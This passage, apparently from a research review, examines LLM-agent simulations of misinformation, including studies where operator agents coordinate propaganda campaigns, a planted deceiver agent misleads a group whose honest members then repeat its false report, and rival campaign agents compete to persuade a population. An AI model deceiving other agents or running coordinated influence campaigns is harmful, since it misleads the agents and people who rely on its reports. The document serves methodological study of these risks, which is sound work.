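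The auditors also report no statistically significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be inaccurate (P = 0.079). As in MOSAIC's comparison of agents with people, a high P-value is only weak evidence that two groups are alike. The similarity score could also miss important errors, because a message that changes "the vaccine works" to "the vaccine doesn't work" is still about the same subject and may score high.

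The supposedly neutral prompt still tells agents to use their own words, so it isn't fully neutral either. As in the other telephone games, agents have no option to repost the message unchanged.

One of the two leading instructions made a false claim more successful, while the other kept messages closer to the truth. To correct for the effect of an instruction, researchers therefore have to rerun the simulation without it, because they can't assume that simulations always exaggerate misinformation.

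### When an instruction is a fair assumption

A researcher might reasonably object that every model has assumptions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model by the economist Thomas Schelling as an example of useful simulation. In that model, simple rules for how people behave lead to segregated neighbourhoods. Nobody objects that Schelling wrote the rules, because his aim was to find out what follows from them. Similarly, researchers could assume that people have confirmation bias and study how far a rumour then spreads in different networks.

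*The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this argument. It allows researchers to build a human trait into their agents if they are studying its effects. For example, making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of cooperation, but not a study of how selfish people behave. Similarly, if the agents in *From Skepticism to Acceptance* were told to be biased, the study can't show that LLM agents are naturally biased, but it might still show what happens in a biased population.

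That defence works only if the agents follow the assumption as the researcher intends. In a traditional agent-based model, a bias might be an explicit rule that halves the weight of opposing evidence. The effect of an instruction to show confirmation bias depends on how the model interprets it, and the reproduction suggests that the instruction may have led agents to accept a claim most of them did not initially hold. Before using such an instruction, researchers should test whether single agents respond as intended to evidence for and against a belief.

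The auditors also exempt studies that ask whether a group of LLM agents shows some behaviour. The exemption makes sense for realism but not for minimal control, because instructing agents to spread rumours would undermine any claim that they do so without being told to.

### Changes that should make no difference

Even after leading instructions are removed, a result may depend on details that no researcher would consider part of the theory, such as whether a persona appears as a paragraph or a table. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such details in two simulations. Neither involved misinformation, so the effect sizes don't carry over directly.

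The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents played ten rounds, and the researchers ran every version 30 times. They described the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in plain prose, a descriptive list or a table.

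When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list format than with the prose format. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing DeepSeek alone would have suggested that format hardly matters.

The effect was even larger when a GPT-5.2 agent played against a program that always cooperates. Against this program, an agent earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so two agents' averages can differ by at most 2 points. Agents with the table averaged 2.00 points more than agents with the prose, so the prose agents must have cooperated, and the table agents defected, in essentially every round.

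This may help explain the contradictory findings that Wu and colleagues describe. One study found that language models forgive betrayal more readily than people do, and another found that they can refuse to cooperate again after a single betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts, and a difference in presentation alone might have produced the contradiction.

The second simulation had 100 agents on a social network, with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The agents saw their neighbours' posts and could reply, repost, write something new or do nothing. Ye and colleagues measured the proportion of replies and reposts between agents on the same side. Most of the changes had modest effects:

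| Change (GPT-5.2) | Interactions on the same side |
|---|---|
| Feed of 5 posts, then 10 | 54.2%, then 56.8% |
| Least, middle and most like-minded network | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Opponents of regulation as hubs, then supporters | 69.0%, then 75.9% |
| More agents active in each round | no significant change |
| Longer memory | no significant change |

All the networks in the test of hubs were designed to be about as like-minded as the middle network in the second row, with the same numbers of links per agent. Yet their results were at least 69 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent for the middle network. This gap of about 15 points is larger than the effect of any change the researchers tested. The particular arrangement of links may have caused it. Each version appears to use one fixed network for all 30 runs. If so, the runs measure how much the agents' choices vary but not how much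 the result depends on the network. Researchers who test a type of network should generate several examples of it.

A study of rumours could be sensitive to much smaller changes than those in the prisoner's dilemma. If writing the persona as a table instead of a paragraph changed the chance of resharing by two percentage points, that could determine whether a rumour dies out or spreads.

### How much testing is enough

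Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A study that only suggests an idea for further research needs to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or run. A claim about why something happens needs tests of the agents, their memory and how they interact. Claims about policy, such as which kind of moderation a platform should adopt, need the most testing.

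One group of researchers has drawn up a checklist of 13 categories of change to test in a simulation. Eight concern the simulation's design, such as the model, the network and the timing of an intervention. The other five concern how that design is presented to the agents, such as wording, formatting and the order of instructions. Testing three versions in each category, one change at a time, would take 27 set-ups. Running each set-up 30 times with each of four models would take 3,240 simulations. Testing every combination would take about 1.6 million set-ups. The researchers therefore recommend testing the changes most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones remain untested.

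They also distinguish changes that should affect a result from those that shouldn't. If a rumour spreads in one type of network but not in another, the claim may still be true for the first type, and they would call it "scope-limited". If the rumour spreads when the persona is written as a paragraph but not as a table, the claim is "implementation-sensitive" and the result is weak evidence about society.

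It is unclear how often researchers already run such tests. Ye and colleagues say that few do, while Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 papers and found at least some such testing in 20. Wu and colleagues counted any test of prompts, models or settings, and 9 of the 20 papers had only partial tests, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to. They also reviewed only highly cited papers and papers from leading conferences, which may be more careful than most.

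### Matching the variety of people

Wu and colleagues are more concerned about a problem that rewording may not fix. Language models tend to give typical answers, so a population of agents can match people's average behaviour without matching their variety. In one experiment they describe, players guessed two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

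Whether a claim spreads can depend on how much accounts differ in their readiness to share it. Suppose that 100 accounts can all see each other, and each shares a claim once a certain number of others, its threshold, have shared it. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one account at each, the account at 0 shares first, then the account at 1, and so on until all 100 have shared the claim. If half the accounts have a threshold of 49 and half have a threshold of 50, the average is still 49.5, but nobody shares it. A simulation that reproduced only people's average threshold could therefore predict no spread where everyone would share the claim.

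Of the 21 papers in the review, 14 compared their results with data on people. All 14 checked averages, but only 9 checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation among agents than among people. Nine papers studied questions for which variation was especially important, but only four of them checked both averages and variation. When averages match but variation doesn't, Wu and colleagues advise researchers to claim only general patterns in the group, such as whether opinions polarise, not exact proportions or the stories of individual agents. When even the averages are wrong, the simulation may be useless for learning about people.

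This advice may be too generous for research on rumours, because whether a claim spreads or dies out is a general pattern, and in the example above it depends entirely on how varied the agents are. Adding more varied personas does not fully solve this problem. Choi and colleagues found that models' answers followed their profiles too closely, so varied personas can produce a population whose members differ in the wrong ways.

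Larooij and Törnberg published their review in 2026 under a new title, *Validation Is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation*. Ye and colleagues cite its argument that language models may make agents more lifelike but add new sources of uncertainty, including cultural biases, random variation and sensitivity to prompts. Wu and colleagues cite its point that real social effects are hard to distinguish from patterns in a model's training data. If so, a simulation can match a well-known finding because the model learned those patterns in training, rather than because it reproduced the social effect.

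The tests complement each other, because a simulation can pass any one of them and still be wrong.

| Test | Main source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove leading instructions and check whether models guess the purpose | *The PIMMUR Principles* | biases that come from the model itself |
| Change the model, the wording and other details | Ye and colleagues | a result that is stable but untrue of people |
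| Compare variation as well as averages | Wu and colleagues | the right amount of variation among the wrong people |
| Compare the outcome with data on people | Larooij and Törnberg | a match due to memorised data or adjusted settings |

### Testing a claim about labels

Suppose a study reports that labelling a rumour as false cuts the number of agents it reaches by 75 per cent. The prompt tells every agent to "avoid sharing false information", whether or not the post has a label. Only the agents shown a label are told that the post is false and therefore covered by the instruction, so the instruction can greatly increase the label's effect.

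The researchers should therefore repeat both halves of the experiment without the instruction. The label itself has to stay, since it is what they are testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* draws the same line for a study of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first number one sees. Showing agents a number is part of the experiment, but telling them to pay attention to it is not. Next, the researchers should change details that ought not to matter and try other models. The results might look like this:

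| Invented example | Agents reached, no label | Agents reached, label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 120 | 30 | 75% |
| Instruction removed | 150 | 105 | 30% |
| Instruction removed, personas in a table | 140 | 101 | 28% |
| Instruction removed, second model | 90 | 60 | 33% |
| Instruction removed, feed in a different data format | 150 | 144 | 4% |

More than half of the original effect came from the instruction. The remaining 30 per cent persists when the persona format or the model changes, but nearly disappears when the same feed is shown in another format. If repeated runs confirmed this, the claim would be what Ye and colleagues call implementation-sensitive.

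Ye and colleagues suggest presenting the same intervention as a warning, a suggestion or a community reminder. If the label's effect depends on this wording, the cause could be a quirk of the model, but people may also react differently to a warning and a suggestion. Only data on people could show which explanation is right. The type of network matters on real platforms too. In the earlier comparison of three networks, the label did not significantly reduce sharing in the scale-free one, so a claim based on that study applies at best to certain networks.

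The researchers should also ask models to guess the purpose of the experiment, since a "false" label makes it fairly obvious. Adding neutral labels to other posts, such as the publication date, might make the purpose harder to guess and would also show whether agents avoid any labeled post.

To apply the test of variety, suppose each share of an unlabelled rumour leads to 1.3 new shares, and the label reduces resharing by 30 per cent on average. If every agent reshares 30 per cent less, each share leads to 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 new shares and the rumour dies out. Among people, the same average could mean that 30 per cent stop sharing the rumour while the other 70 per cent ignore the label. If the people who ignore it mostly follow each other, each share within their group still leads to nearly 1.3 new ones, and the rumour keeps spreading there. The researchers would therefore need to know who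 responds to labels as well as the average response.

Even if the effect passed all these tests, the researchers could conclude only that labels reduce sharing among the models tested. To make the same claim about people, they would need an experiment in which real users see the same posts with and without labels.

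## Simulated influence campaigns and campaigns between agent populations

Most of the experiments described so far plant a claim and leave it to spread. In a simulated influence campaign, some agents are instructed to promote something throughout the run. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that groups of AI agents can now coordinate by themselves, infiltrate online communities and fabricate consensus. The paper describes people as the targets, but LLM agents also read what other agents write, so one population of agents could target another.

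### What counts as disinformation among agents

Disinformation comes from a source that intends to mislead, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Researchers can avoid this question by using criteria they can check. They can count an agent's message as disinformation if the claim is false or misleading by some standard outside the conversation, and the agent either has instructions to mislead or represents the claim as false elsewhere, such as in a private answer. The disinformation succeeds if it changes a recipient's stated beliefs or behavior.

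Suppose someone orders an agent to promote a false claim about a vaccine, and the agent says the claim is true when questioned privately. If its orders don't tell it to mislead anyone, the agent is spreading misinformation. But if the person who gave the order knows the claim is false, that person is the source of disinformation and the agent only delivers it. The agent's posts would look the same either way, so researchers also need to see its instructions and know who wrote them.

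When an agent believes a deliberate lie and repeats it, the lie becomes misinformation, so removing the agent that started it may not stop the spread.

A claim about an invented world can also be disinformation, because the simulator sets the facts. If the program's records place a turnip in the pantry, an agent that says the turnip is in a bottle is wrong. The model can't have learned the answer in training, which makes the experiment cleaner but leaves the agents with only each other's reports to rely on. A model that reads a false claim about vaccines, by contrast, has already learned a lot about the subject in training.

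Propaganda is material that promotes a cause, and it may be true. A thousand accurate posts in praise of a candidate are propaganda but not disinformation. If the accounts pose as independent voters, the posts could still mislead readers by falsely implying that many independent people support the candidate. Researchers would need to measure whether recipients believed this implied claim.

### Ten operators among forty ordinary users

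*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a platform like X with 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a campaign hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it. A version of the study appeared at The Web Conference in April 2026.

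The researchers compared three levels of coordination. At the lowest level, the operators shared a goal but did not know who else was working on it. At the middle level, each operator also had a list of its teammates. At the highest level, the operators met privately every five steps to review their recent performance and propose strategies. A separate model then condensed the proposals into a list of five for all the operators to follow. The researchers ran each level three times, for 50 steps each time.

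| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between operators that were in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts that operators reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
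| Original posts with the campaign hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary agents' reshares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that naming the teammates produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. The links between operators support this, but joint planning led to somewhat more reshares by ordinary agents.

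Most of the clustering was already there when operators knew only the goal. In that condition, 82 per cent of their reshares went to fellow operators, compared with the roughly 18 per cent expected if they had reshared other accounts at random (9 of the 49 other accounts were operators). Operators didn't need to know they were on a team for this to happen. Only they knew the hashtag at the start, so any agent told to promote it would mostly find operators' posts to reshare.

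The further rise to 96 per cent may be partly an artefact of the instructions. According to the main text, the levels differ only in the information available, and no agent receives explicit guidelines for coordination. But according to the appendix, the prompt with the teammates' names adds "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them. A run with the names but without the instructions would separate the two.

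Three runs per level are also too few for firm comparisons. Even if all three runs at one level scored higher than all three at another, the usual rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, because that outcome and its reverse are 2 of the 20 possible arrangements. The paper's significant results come from tests on individual posts, comments, cascades or pairs of agents, which are not independent because they come from the same few runs. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge the small number of runs and don't test the network measures for significance.

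The effect on ordinary agents is harder to judge. The hashtag figures cover all posts, apparently including the operators' own. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after seeing no more than ten operator posts that contained it, while opposed agents needed more. Using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign, as the paper points out, and nobody asked the agents what they thought of the candidate.

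The campaign also spread mainly by broadcast. The average cascade was 0.53 to 0.60 reposts or replies deep, so at least 40 per cent of operators' posts drew no response. Ordinary agents could hardly avoid the campaign, because operators made up a fifth of the population and each agent received up to 100 recommended posts per step.

### How much direction the operators had

The University of Southern California announced the study in March 2026 with a headline that said agents could coordinate propaganda campaigns "without human direction". Ballon's article under the headline, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, makes a weaker claim. It says that a government or political operative would set the goal and designate the agents as a team, and that the system can then run with "limited human guidance".

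The experiment's designers chose the goal, hashtag, team members and discussion schedule. According to the appendix, a random draw determined which kinds of action an agent took, such as posting or following, and the model wrote the content. At the highest level of coordination, the agents also proposed their own strategies. The agents therefore acted without step-by-step human direction.

Because of this difference, the study suggests that someone could run a campaign with few staff, but not that agents would start one without being asked. The candidate was fictitious and the researchers did not check the operators' posts for accuracy, so the study is about coordinated propaganda and doesn't measure disinformation. Ballon also reports that a later run with 500 agents produced consistent results, but gives no figures.

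### A campaign that records every exposure

A campaign can produce thousands of posts that hardly anyone sees. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore records what happens to a post from publication to any change in a reader's attitude. The system builds on OASIS and has an audience of "civilians" and a group of operators who post from public accounts. A manager sends the operators private guidance but never posts.

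Each campaign has ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering (relaying campaign material through other accounts), integration, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. The phase determines what the operators may do. For example, they publish nothing during reconnaissance, and campaign material first appears during content production.

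When a civilian encounters a post, the program can create an exposure record. A judge model then rates the post's relevance to the attitude under study, its stance and its persuasiveness, and gives a confidence level. The civilian's attitude is a number from 0 to 10, and a formula changes it by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the persuasiveness of the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is the civilian's sensitivity, λ is a rate set for each attitude, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. The repetition weight r starts at 1 and shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum.

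With the invented values p = 0.5, τ = 0.6, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1, d = 1 and γ = 0.8, the attitude rises by 0.024. If r halves with each repetition, the next encounter with the same post adds 0.012. The researchers therefore decide in advance how repetition works, whereas in the experiments of Bouleimen and colleagues its effect came from the models and varied widely between them.

For each campaign run, the researchers also ran a baseline with the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. They define lift as the difference between the changes in average attitude in the two runs. For example, if a campaign against an institution ran and trust in it fell by 0.5, compared with 0.2 in the baseline, the lift would be 0.3. The main results come from 13 such pairs of runs using the model Gemma 4 31B, with 10,000 civilians in each run and 1,000 operators in each campaign run.

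| Aim of the campaign | Lift | Exposures per civilian | Exposures that changed the attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 50 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 50 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 60 | 90.4% |

All three lifts are statistically significant (p < 0.001). With 13 pairs, the test's lowest possible p-value is about 0.0002, so the campaign must have had the intended effect in nearly every pair. The effects are small, at 1 to 3 per cent of the scale, although there was one operator for every ten civilians. Their size is weak evidence about persuasion because it depends on settings such as λ.

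The formula also largely determines the direction of the effect. If its other factors are positive, a post that the judge rates as favouring the campaign can never move a civilian against the campaign. A positive lift was therefore likely once enough of the operators' posts reached civilians. The same model appears to have written the posts and judged how persuasive they were. Nobody asked the civilians for their opinions, so the lift does not measure a change in stated belief.

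The comparison doesn't show that coordination made a difference, because the campaign runs also had 1,000 extra accounts pushing in one direction. A further control could keep those accounts and their volume of posts but remove the manager and the phases. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 42.6 per cent of the measured civilian posts were about that subject. The researchers did not measure this share in the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the discussion the campaign caused.

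Olejnik and colleagues say that their results are not estimates of real-world persuasion. They offer the system as a way to make a campaign's assumptions explicit and trace each result to particular posts. They also ran it with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that it works at that size. The three campaigns targeted attitudes, which are neither true nor false, so this too is a study of propaganda.

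### One deceiver in a group of five

An experiment in *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does meet the definition of disinformation. Five agents have to work out where an object is after several moves. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. No agent sees every move, but they can find the answer by combining what they saw.

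Two agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. In the honest version of the story, Hannah reports it. In the deceptive version, she adds an invented fourth move that puts the turnip back in the bottle. In other stories, the deceiver claims to have watched longer than it did, or presents an old message as a recent one. The agents exchange reports, hold three rounds of discussion, and privately name a location or answer "unknown".

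The team ran both versions of 120 stories with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents, for 360 runs per version. The results exclude the agent that lies in the deceptive version, so a majority means at least three of the other four.

| Final result | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
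| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |

The drop from 72.50 to 14.17 per cent partly reflects the design of the deceptive stories, not only failures of reasoning. Yan and colleagues designed the stories so that the evidence supports two answers, one if the deceiver is unreliable and another if the honest witness to the last move is unreliable. Agents know from the prompt that at most one participant may be unreliable, but not which one. A careful agent that had not seen the last move should therefore answer "unknown".

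The clearer failure is that 43.33 per cent of groups settled on the deceiver's answer, three times as many as settled on the true one. If the agents had been guessing between two equally supported answers, neither answer should have had such an advantage. The agents may have read an invented later move as an update to the other reports, not a contradiction of them. Invented moves did the most damage of the three kinds of deception, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

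Agents that had not seen the last move referred to the honest witness and the deceiver about equally often, but by the final round 70.7 per cent of their statements endorsed the deceiver's answer and 25.4 per cent endorsed the honest witness's.

A false report can also keep misleading a group after the deceiver leaves. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver gave one false report and left before the discussion. The group then reached a true majority in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 when the same agent left without reporting anything. In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the false report and 197 endorsed it, so the deceiver's disinformation had become misinformation that other agents passed on in good faith.

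Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no first-hand evidence. When the observers only read the discussion, a majority of them chose the deceiver's location in 18 runs and the true location in 32. A majority of the original participants chose the deceiver's location in 51 runs and the true location in 31. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities in the combined group fell by 90 per cent, but true majorities also became less common, so the observers reduced false agreement mostly by making the group less certain.

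These results are directly relevant to LLM agents, because the participants are LLM agents combining partial reports, as such systems may have to do in practice. The conclusion is limited to the models and settings tested. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 ran with low reasoning effort and DeepSeek with none, so agents that reasoned for longer might notice more often that the evidence supports two answers. The warning about an unreliable participant also reveals part of the experiment's purpose, a problem that *The PIMMUR Principles* found in many simulations.

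The results are only indirect evidence about people, and Yan and colleagues warn against generalising from them to human groups. People can judge a speaker by reputation or past behaviour, and they differ from one another more than five copies of the same model do. Testing people on the same stories would show whether they also favour the deceiver's answer.

The researchers gave the deceiver a fixed false account, and the model decided only how to present it. The prompt for the deceiver's public statements even left out what it had seen for itself. Its statements count as disinformation because it had instructions to mislead, so the study doesn't show that models choose to deceive.

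### Rival campaigns for the same population

A real campaign may face opponents. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, had two campaign agents try to persuade 30 other agents, one arguing for a claim and the other against it. Each side could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, one recipient at a time. The simulation then ran for eight rounds without messages to test whether any effect lasted. The recipients stated their opinions in writing, and another model scored them from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance).

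The researchers tested eight claims, from the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. They also ran the simulation for each claim without a campaign. Even then, average opinion moved by up to 0.15 points towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. For the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change when both sides campaigned. Researchers who only compared opinions before and after the campaign would have attributed all of the change to the messages.

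The campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, often did not argue their assigned side. On MMR, the agent told to support the false claim argued against it in 97 per cent of its messages. The agent told to support the claim that 5G networks harm health asserted it in only 7 per cent of its messages and hedged in 55 per cent. On vaccination and child mortality, the agent told to argue against the claim supported it in 58 per cent of its messages.

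Both campaigns in the supposed contest over MMR therefore argued against the false claim. Someone who looked only at the agents' roles might conclude that the population had resisted disinformation, when it had received hardly any. Researchers need to check the content of the messages before they measure their effect. On three contested claims, such as whether remote work lowers productivity, both sides mostly did as instructed, and each side working alone moved opinion in its own direction. None of the effects faded during the quiet rounds.

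Nasim and Fay also varied when each side spent its budget. When the campaigns argued over whether economic growth can be separated from carbon emissions, the supporting side did best if the two campaigns were active at different times, while the opposing side usually did best if they overlapped. So there was no pair of schedules that both sides would want to keep, whereas a matching simulation with rule-based agents had one. The average gain from avoiding overlap was only 0.042 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Smaller tests on another topic and another network showed a similar pattern.

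This simulation comes closest to a conflict between groups of agents, but both campaigns target the same population. In some runs, the researchers divided that population into two communities with different starting opinions, and the campaigns mainly narrowed the gap between those opinions. Both communities ran on the same model and followed the same rules, and neither was trying to influence the other.

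### From one population to two

A real test of one agent population against another would need the two to have separate owners, each choosing its population's models, goals, memory and rules about whom to admit or trust. Searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, for work since mid-2025 found no such simulation.

Related experiments place competing agents in the same system. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes agents that claim false identities to eliminate opponents in the party game Werewolf, but both sides play by the same rules in a single game. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes experiments in which a committed minority of agents, once large enough, got the rest of its population to adopt a different convention. These experiments tested the spread of a convention, not a false claim.

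| | Orlando and colleagues | Olejnik and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Nasim and Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders | 10 operators | 1,000 operators, 1 manager | 1 deceiver | 2 rival campaign agents |
| Recipients | 40 | 10,000 | 4 | 30 |
| Same model on both sides | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Facts set or checked | no | no | yes, by the simulator | partly: some claims are contested |
| Outcome | reshares and hashtags | attitudes set by a formula | votes | written opinions |
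| Protection for recipients | none | none | observers, in a follow-up | an opposing campaign |

Even together, these findings don't show that one population of agents could deceive another. Orlando and colleagues' operators coordinated a campaign to spread a hashtag, but nobody measured whether they changed any beliefs. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, a single false report could mislead a group, but the agents were already members of one team and had to rely on each other's reports to do their task. Neither experiment tests whether a coordinated group of outsiders could win the trust of agents that are free to ignore them.

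The main reason to take the possibility seriously is that Yan and colleagues' deceiver did not have to coordinate with anyone or even stay for the discussion, because the honest agents spread the deception themselves. An outside population might therefore need only one trusted route into the group. The main reason for doubt is that the simulations leave out, or fix in advance, many of the factors that would determine whether it could find one.

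### What the missing features could change

In three of the four experiments, senders and recipients ran on the same model. This could make a campaign look too effective if a model is more easily persuaded by arguments in its own style, or too weak if recipients have the same knowledge that makes senders less likely to lie. It also makes recipients unusually alike. Suppose 20 agents see each share of a false claim, and each agent reshares it with probability 0.08 on model A or 0.01 on model B. If all the agents run on model A, each share leads to 1.6 more on average, so the claim can keep spreading. If they all run on model B, each share leads to only 0.2 more, so the claim dies out.

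| Invented example | R |
|---|---|
| Only model A | 1.6 |
| Half A and half B, mixed at random | 0.9 |
| Only model B | 0.2 |

The claim can spread through a population of only A agents but dies out in the mixed population. It can still spread among the A agents there if they mostly follow each other. A simulation with one model can't show which outcome applies to a target that uses several models.

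None of the simulations tests identity checks. Yan and colleagues' groups are closed, so outsiders can't enter and nobody can pose as someone else. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the operators are on the platform from the start, and ordinary users can't find out who controls an account.

Such checks could matter a great deal for claims that can only just spread. In the earlier example with R = 1.2, about one claim in three avoided dying out. If ten outside accounts each introduce the claim separately, the probability that at least one attempt survives is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent. If an identity check blocks nine of the ten accounts, the probability falls to 33 per cent. With R = 0.8, no attempt can grow without limit, and each leads to five sharers on average with or without a check. Researchers therefore need to know how readily claims spread within the target population before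 they can judge how much a check would help.

Olejnik and colleagues leave moderation and counter-campaigns to future work. They also plan to distinguish content that people see in a feed from content that reaches AI agents through searches, summaries or training data. An attack on an agent population might not involve social media posts, in which case a simulated feed would miss it.

The experimenters also set the goals on both sides. This may be realistic for the senders, since someone would direct a real campaign. But the results apply to agents under orders and do not show how often agents would start a campaign themselves. The recipients have little to lose if they believe something false. An agent that buys goods or changes software for its owner might check a claim more carefully, or its owner might require it to.

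Short memories could bias the results in either direction. Yan and colleagues' groups discuss one story and then start again, so agents can't learn to distrust a deceiver. Nasim and Fay's agents carry forward an opinion of at most 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words, with a reminder of their starting position. Agents that kept longer records could identify accounts that had misled them before. But longer records could also let a campaign build trust with accurate posts before it introduced a false one.

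The number of agents also affects the results. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse individual preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result from five or even 50 agents will hold for thousands.

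A direct experiment would give two populations different models and owners and let them exchange messages. Researchers would compare runs with no contact, ordinary contact, a campaign of true claims, and a campaign of false ones, to separate the effect of false claims from the effect of contact. They would check that the senders made the false claims, question copies of the recipients privately, and record what the recipients did. They would then repeat the runs with identity checks, longer memories, and other pairs of models. For example, if the false campaign changed beliefs only when both populations used the same model, the cause would be a shared weakness of that model rather than a general ability of one agent population to deceive another.

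## Observations of Moltbook, a live network of agents

Moltbook is a public website where LLM agents talk to each other with no researcher in charge. In all the simulations described so far, researchers chose the agents, wrote their prompts and controlled what they saw. The site works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and other comments, vote, and follow one another, while people are meant only to read. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site.

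Moltbook is still running but is much less active than at first. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that about 185,000 agents wrote between the launch and 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten. Agents still write about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents start posting or commenting each day.

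Moltbook is a useful check on simulations because thousands of owners set up its agents for their own reasons, and nobody planted claims for a study. A pattern that appears both on Moltbook and in a simulation is less likely to come from one researcher's prompt.

### The instructions that agents share

The agents share some instructions. They run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file and installs Moltbook's instructions, which tell the agent to fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals and follow it.

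*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived versions of these instructions with activity in the first 40 days. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell by 88 per cent. When a later version told agents not to post just because they had been quiet for a while, daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Other things on the site were changing at the same time, but they can't easily explain an 88 per cent drop straight after a hard limit.

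The instructions also advised agents to correct wrong posts and upvote helpful ones, but agents largely ignored this advice. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the checklist and disregard advice outside it. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because after upvoting became a step in the checklist, the proportion of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, over four days of data. None of the changes they describe made correction a step, so Moltbook may lack corrections only because the checklist didn't include them.

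### How common propaganda is

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, studied 673,127 posts made up to 5 March. They used GPT-4o-mini to label whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda. A post counted as political if it was about public power, such as elections, laws or wars. It counted as propaganda if it used persuasive techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, in a deliberate attempt to shape what a group thinks or does.

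The model labelled 6.3 per cent of posts as propaganda, 2.5 per cent as political and 1.0 per cent as both. It labelled 42 per cent of the political posts as propaganda.

These percentages are rough. Two experts labelled 400 posts to check the model's propaganda labels, and their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65. If the model had labelled half of those posts as propaganda, it and an expert disagreed on about 17.5 per cent of them. If every disagreement was a false alarm, only about 4 per cent of all posts are propaganda by the expert's standard. If the disagreements were spread evenly over labelled and unlabelled posts, the figure is about 22 per cent, because most posts are unlabelled and the model would have missed propaganda in many of them. The kappa alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

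Only 1,402 of the 93,714 agents posted political propaganda. Ten of them wrote 24 per cent of it, and the top 100 wrote 61 per cent. Five communities contained 70 per cent of these posts, but that mostly reflects the size of the largest, m/general, which had 56 per cent of the political propaganda and 62 per cent of all posts. In a few small communities, such as one about elections, most posts were political propaganda.

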